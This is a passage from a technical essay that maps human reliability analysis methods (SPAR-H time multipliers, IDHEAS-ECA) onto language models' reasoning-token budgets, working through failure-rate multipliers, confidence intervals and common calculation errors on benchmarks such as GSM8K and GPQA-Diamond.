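The analyst can turn $M$ back into a failure rate with SPAR-H's adjustment formula, using $p_0$ as the base probability and $M$ as the multiplier.

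For the interval, let $f$ and $s$ be the numbers of failures and successes in each condition. The standard error of $\ln M$ is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{f_1} + \frac{1}{s_1} + \frac{1}{f_0} + \frac{1}{s_0}}.$$

The formula assumes that the two conditions used different questions. When they used the same ones, as they should, the interval it gives is usually too wide. A better method is to draw questions at random with replacement, keeping both results for each question together, and recalculate $M$ from each new sample. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values gives the interval. Wang and colleagues resampled questions this way to get intervals for their differences in accuracy.

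The fifth step needs care if some baseline runs hit their own limit, because their full lengths are unknown. Nie and colleagues use Kaplan-Meier estimation, a survival analysis method that treats such a run as longer than the limit by an unknown amount. It can estimate the median if more than half the runs finished, but not the mean.

### A hard cap on grade-school problems

With a cap of 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-8B was right on 93.1% of the 1,319 GSM8K questions, so the baseline failure rate is 6.9%. With a cap of 512 tokens, it failed on 43.1%:

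$$M = \frac{0.431/0.569}{0.069/0.931} = \frac{0.757}{0.0741} \approx 10.2.$$

There were about 568 failures and 751 successes under the tight cap, and 91 and 1,228 in the baseline. The standard error of $\ln M$ is about 0.122, and the 95% interval for $M$ runs from 8.0 to 13. The ratio of the failure rates is only 6.2. With a cap of 256 tokens, the failure rate is 82.0%, which is 11.9 times the baseline rate. The odds multiplier is then about 61, with an interval of 48 to 80.

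In the baseline, the model used 744 tokens on average. The 512-token cap is 69% of that, close to the two thirds at which SPAR-H applies a multiplier of 10. The 256-token cap is 34%. SPAR-H has no level there, but it leaves out a 10-minute THERP entry, which is a third of the nominal 30 minutes and corresponds to a multiplier of 50. The model's results therefore lie close to the HRA values at two points.

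### Why the match may be a coincidence

The agreement depends on treating the 2,048-token cap as nominal time. That cap is 2.75 times the average use, which would count as expansive time if we ignore SPAR-H's 30-minute minimum. SPAR-H's failure probability rises from 0.0001 with expansive time to 0.1 with barely adequate time, a factor of 1,000. The nominal label can reasonably be defended because a run that ends by itself leaves its spare tokens unused, while a crew can use spare minutes for checks. If we accept that defense, though, we also have to accept that SPAR-H's credit for extra time has no counterpart here.

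The ratio of 69% is uncertain too. About 7% of the baseline runs hit the 2,048-token cap, and the average of 744 tokens counts them as if they had ended there. If they had continued to 4,096 tokens, the average would be about 890 and the ratio 57%. Using the median of 540 tokens instead of the average gives a ratio of 95%.

The failure rates behind the two multipliers of 10 also differ. SPAR-H's multiplier raises a crew's chance of failure from 1% to 10%, while the model's raises its chance of failure from 7% to 43%. At the higher rates, the model fails about four times as often as the crew, which a risk analyst couldn't tell from the multiplier alone.

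Scoring and chance variation can move the multiplier outside its interval of 8.0 to 13. The run that scored 65.2% at 512 tokens would give a multiplier of 7.2 with the same baseline. One of the paper's two scoring methods gave a model 32 extra tokens to state its answer after a cutoff, which may explain part of the difference. In a system that rejects every unfinished response, the failure rate at 512 tokens is 63.0%. The multiplier is then about 19 if 99% of the finished baseline runs were right.

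GSM8K is also an easy test, and Qwen3-8B is only one model. The same paper reports results for a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, this model used 378 tokens on average and failed on 36.2% of the GSM8K questions. A cap of 256 tokens, 68% of that average, raised the failure rate to 80.1%. The odds multiplier is 7.1, with an interval of about 5.9 to 8.5, which is some evidence that a multiplier around 10 isn't specific to one model. The 68% is uncertain, though, because the paper's text gives the average as 447 tokens, which would make it 57%.

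On MATH-500, a harder test, the multipliers are much smaller. The DeepSeek model's odds of failure rose by a factor of 2.4 under a cap at 47% of its average length, and Qwen3-8B's rose by a factor of 2.0 at 80%. Both baselines had a cap of 4,096 tokens, which cut off many runs, so a baseline with a higher cap would probably give larger multipliers.

A poor baseline can even make the multiplier match one from HRA. Qwen3.5-9B scored 15.5% on GSM8K with 512 tokens and 66.8% with 2,048, which gives a multiplier of 11. But only 56% of its runs finished within 2,048 tokens, so the baseline meant to represent unlimited tokens was also too short. The model scored 93.2% on the same questions with reasoning turned off. Using that score as a rough estimate of its accuracy with enough tokens gives a multiplier of about 75.

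### Forced answers at 1,500 tokens

When the software makes the model answer at the limit, the multipliers are much lower. Averaged over Wang and colleagues' seven models and five tests, the failure rate rises from 23.1% to 28.3% at 1,500 tokens:

$$M = \frac{0.283/0.717}{0.231/0.769} \approx 1.3.$$

The multiplier is 2.8 on GPQA-Diamond and 1.2 on MedQA. With no reasoning tokens, the average multiplier is only 2.9, because the models still answer more than half the questions correctly.

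These figures include runs that finished before the limit. For the runs that the limit cut off, accuracy fell from roughly 68% to 56%, and the multiplier is about 1.7, still far below 10.

The GPQA-Diamond figure is less precise than it would be with 1,382 independent runs, because the seven models answered the same 198 questions. The interval would be 2.3 to 3.4 if all the runs were independent, and 1.6 to 4.8 if the other six models added no information beyond the first. The correct width should be somewhere between these two, and both intervals exclude 10.

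### The cases beside the HRA values

For hard caps, the second column is the cap divided by the model's mean output under the largest cap tested. For forced answers, it is 1,500 divided by the median of the seven models' median trace lengths. The last column gives the multiplier for the nearest SPAR-H diagnosis level, ignoring the 30-minute minimum. The early-exit row uses Zheng and Chen's 768 questions, where stopping early reduced mean output by a third.

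| Case | Budget divided by usual length | Failure without and with the limit | Plain ratio | Odds multiplier | HRA multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap, Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, 512 | 0.69 | 6.9%, 43.1% | 6.2 | 10.2 | 10 |
| Hard cap, Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, 256 | 0.34 | 6.9%, 82.0% | 11.9 | 61 | None (50 in Petro-HRA) |
| Hard cap, DeepSeek 8B, GSM8K, 256 | 0.68 | 36.2%, 80.1% | 2.2 | 7.1 | 10 |
| Hard cap, DeepSeek 8B, GSM8K, 512 | 1.35 | 36.2%, 40.4% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
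| Hard cap, DeepSeek 8B, MATH-500, 1,024 | 0.47 | 51.0%, 71.6% | 1.4 | 2.4 | None |
| Hard cap, Qwen3-8B, MATH-500, 2,048 | 0.80 | 29.0%, 45.2% | 1.6 | 2.0 | Between 1 and 10 |
| Forced answer, GPQA-Diamond | 0.44 | 11.7%, 27.1% | 2.3 | 2.8 | None |
| Forced answer, MedXpertQA | 0.71 | 51.1%, 52.5% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 10 |
| Forced answer, SuperGPQA | 0.73 | 33.7%, 40.3% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 10 |
| Forced answer, MedQA | 2.5 | 4.9%, 5.9% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.01 |
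| Forced answer, MMLU-Pro | 3.2 | 13.9%, 15.7% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| Forced answer, mean of five tests | Mixed | 23.1%, 28.3% | 1.2 | 1.3 | None |
| No reasoning, mean of five tests | 0 | 23.1%, 46.6% | 2.0 | 2.9 | Certain failure |
| Early exit, 768 questions | 0.67 | 14.8%, 15.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 |

Five rows have a ratio between 0.67 and 0.73, but their odds multipliers range from 1.0 to 10.2. The kind of limit seems to matter more than the ratio. The two large multipliers come from hard caps on GSM8K, while the three conditions in which the software obtained an answer or chose when to stop have multipliers of at most 1.3.

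The measured multipliers also follow a different curve from SPAR-H's. When the budget exceeds the usual length, they level off near 1, because the baseline is the model's performance with ample tokens, while SPAR-H's keep falling to 0.01. Below the usual length, the multiplier for a hard cap rises steeply, but the average for forced answers reaches only 2.9 at zero tokens.

### The truncation rate as a chance of running out of time

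A hard cap may have a better counterpart in the NRC's newer method. Hunter, Pan and colleagues write that the agency is exploring a move from SPAR-H to IDHEAS-ECA for assessing events and degraded conditions. If the time available is fixed at $t$, that method's probability of running out of time reduces to

$$P_t = P(T_{\text{reqd}} > t) = 1 - F_{\text{reqd}}(t).$$

The share of runs that a cap of $b$ tokens cuts off is $P(L > b) = 1 - F(b)$. The human version has the same form, with time in place of length. The NRC illustrates it with a confined-space scenario, in which a bell curve shows the time required and a line at 60 seconds marks the time available.

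Xing and colleagues allow a single value for the time available but warn that it makes $P_t$ too low, because plant conditions vary. The warning doesn't apply to a fixed cap on one request, but it does apply when several steps of a job share one token budget, since a long early step leaves fewer tokens for the later ones. Xing and colleagues describe the same dependence between a crew's actions.

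The method's shortcut, which assumes that the time required is lognormal with a standard deviation of 0.28, works badly for tokens. The table applies it to Qwen3-8B's median length of 540 tokens on GSM8K.

| Cap | Share cut off, by the shortcut | Share cut off, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| 512 | 57% | 62.6% |
| 2,048 | About 0.0001% | 7.2% |

The 512-token figures are closer than they look, because Nie and colleagues count a run as finished only if it used less than 95% of the cap. Counting every run that ended before the cap lowers the measured share of unfinished runs to 58.7%. But the shortcut predicts that 95% of runs will finish within 856 tokens, and only 93% had finished by 2,048, so an analyst should use the measured lengths. IDHEAS-ECA's software also accepts five points of a distribution instead of a formula, which Xing and colleagues suggest when people fall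 into two distinct groups. This option would suit models whose runs are either short or very long.

*Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), a conference paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, warns that a point estimate of crew time can hide the risk from variability. A ratio such as 0.69 has the same problem, because it describes the average run and doesn't show that the cap cuts off more than half of the runs.

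The analogy breaks down in one respect. IDHEAS-ECA counts every action that runs out of time as a failure, but the text of an unfinished run can contain a right answer. Let $P_c = 1 - a_c$ be the error rate of finished runs and $a_t$ the accuracy of unfinished ones. The model's failure rate is then

$$P = \bigl[1 - (1-P_c)(1-P_t)\bigr] - a_t P_t.$$

The part in brackets is the IDHEAS-ECA formula. For Qwen3-8B at 512 tokens, it gives $1 - 0.990 \times 0.374 = 0.630$. Subtracting $0.318 \times 0.626 = 0.199$ for the answers that the scoring software salvaged from unfinished runs leaves the measured 0.431. If a system rejects unfinished responses, $a_t$ is zero and the model fits the IDHEAS-ECA formula exactly.

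### Thresholds that average into a curve

SPAR-H's time levels are steps, while a model's failure rate falls smoothly as the budget grows. A smooth curve can still come from questions that each have a sharp threshold. Under Lee and colleagues' threshold rule, the failure rate over $n$ questions is the share whose thresholds $\tau_i$ exceed the budget:

$$P(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\tau_i > b].$$

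Nie and colleagues sorted the GSM8K questions by the smallest budget at which Qwen3-8B solved them. The model solved 11.8% with 128 tokens, another 25.8% with 256 and another 30.7% with 512. Under the threshold rule, the overall failure rate would fall from 88% to 62% to 32% with no visible step, even though each question would switch from failure to success at a single budget.

The rule isn't exact here either. The model solved 68.2% of the questions with at least one budget up to 512 tokens but only 65.2% with 512 itself, so it failed about 3% of the questions at 512 tokens that it had answered correctly with a smaller budget. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the model revising correct answers, though some of the successes at smaller budgets may have been luck.

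An average failure rate of 50% could mean that the model has an even chance of failing each question, or that it always fails half of them and never fails the rest. A human error probability (HEP) is supposed to describe one defined task, so an analyst should look at the results for similar questions before treating a pooled rate as an HEP.

Whether failure is ever certain for the whole set depends on the scoring. With a hard cap of 128 tokens, Qwen3-8B finished none of its 1,319 GSM8K runs, so a system that rejects incomplete responses would have failed every time. The true success rate under that scoring is very probably below 0.23%. When the scoring software searched the unfinished text for a number, 3.0% of the answers were right. With forced answers on the multiple-choice tests, failure was never close to certain.

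### How the calculation goes wrong

The plain ratio cannot reach 10 when the baseline failure rate is above 10%, because the failure rate under the limit would have to exceed 100%. This is the case on four of Wang and colleagues' five tests. An analyst who used only plain ratios could conclude that a limit on one of these tests is milder than SPAR-H's, even though no limit could have produced a ratio of 10.

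Guessing lowers the ceiling on the multiplier. A model that picks at random among four options fails 75% of the time. Compared with the 11.7% baseline on GPQA-Diamond, this gives a plain ratio of 6.4 and an odds multiplier of about 23. The usual correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, and replaces accuracy $A$ with $(A - g)/(1 - g)$, where $g$ is the chance of a lucky guess. It raises the GPQA-Diamond multiplier from 2.8 to 3.1. The correction is rough because a model can often eliminate some of the options. It shouldn't be used if the real system also chooses from a list and benefits from lucky guesses.

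Pooling easy and hard questions can make a large odds multiplier look small. For example, if a model fails 1% of the time on half the questions and 50% of the time on the other half, a limit that multiplies the odds of failure by 10 on every question raises those rates to 9.2% and 90.9%. The pooled rate rises from 25.5% to 50.0%, an odds multiplier of 2.9. This effect may partly explain the low multipliers for forced answers. On Wang and colleagues' tests, the pooled accuracy gives a multiplier of 1.3, while the five separate multipliers average 1.5. Splitting the questions more finely might raise the multiplier further, but pooling can't explain a multiplier close to 1 if the failure rate barely changed on any group of questions.

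Small samples can't resolve failure rates near SPAR-H's 1%. If a model fails 1% of the time and a limit multiplies its odds of failure by 10, its new failure rate is 9.2%. With $n$ runs in each condition, the standard error of $\ln M$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{0.01} + \frac{1}{0.99} + \frac{1}{0.092} + \frac{1}{0.908}\right)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{113}{n}}.$$

Nearly all of the 113 comes from the rare failures in the baseline. A test with 500 questions would have about five of them, and the interval for a true multiplier of 10 would run from about 4 to 25. To narrow it to within a factor of 1.5 either way, the analyst needs

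$$n = \frac{113}{(\ln 1.5 / 1.96)^2} \approx 2{,}600$$

runs in each condition. Checking SPAR-H's multiplier of 0.1 for extra time is harder still, because the failure rate would fall to about 0.1%. An interval within a factor of two would take nearly 9,000 runs in each condition. Repeating the same questions doesn't add as much information as new ones, since a question that fails once is likely to fail again.

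The last error is to count difficulty twice. A fixed reasoning budget mostly affects hard questions, so a multiplier measured under it can already include the effect of complexity. An analyst who also applies SPAR-H's separate complexity factor may be attributing the same failures to both time and complexity.

Wang and colleagues' results on SuperGPQA show how large the error can be. At 1,500 tokens, the odds multiplier is 1.1 for easy questions, 1.2 for middle ones and 1.9 for hard ones. Under that limit, the odds of failure on hard questions are 2.5 times those on easy ones. An analyst who uses this ratio to measure complexity and then multiplies it by 1.9 for the shortage of tokens gets 4.7. But the odds of failure on a hard question with the limit are only 2.7 times those on an easy question without it. The analyst can get this figure by measuring complexity without the limit, which gives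 1.43, and multiplying that by the 1.9 for hard questions.

Human reliability analysts face the same problem, which Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022) study for SPAR-H in *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*. Xing and colleagues advise analysts to start with the three base factors, which include task complexity, and to leave out any later factor that describes a difficulty already covered. For a model, the equivalent is to leave out the complexity factor if the measured failure rate comes from questions as hard as the ones the system will face.

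### What to record, and when to use a curve

Another analyst should be able to recalculate the multiplier and see what it applies to. This requires a record of:

- the kind of limit, the budget in tokens, and whether it covers the answer as well as the reasoning
- the baseline limit and the share of baseline runs that reached it
- the numbers of right, wrong and missing answers in each condition
- the mean and median lengths, with the budget divided by each
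- the plain ratio, the odds multiplier and its interval, for each level of difficulty
- the failure rate with no reasoning, and the chance of a lucky guess.

An analyst who has measured the failure rate under the budget the system will use can put that rate straight into the risk model, without a multiplier. A multiplier is useful for extending a result to a case nobody has measured, but the evidence for doing so is poor. Applying the DeepSeek model's GSM8K multiplier of 7.1 to its 51% failure rate on MATH-500 predicts a failure rate of 88% with a cap at 68% of the usual length. The measured rate was 72%, even though the cap was tighter.

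A measured curve of failure against budget is the better choice when the budget may change, when the questions vary in difficulty, or when the baseline failure rate is above a few percent. If the cap is hard and unannounced and the system rejects unfinished responses, the analyst can build the curve by running the model once on each question with a generous limit and recording each output's length and whether its answer is right. The failure rate at any smaller cap $b$ is then 1 minus the share of runs that both finished within $b$ tokens and were right. If the system instead forces an answer at the cap, the curve takes more work, because the software has to cut each trace at every budget of interest and prompt the model for an answer there.
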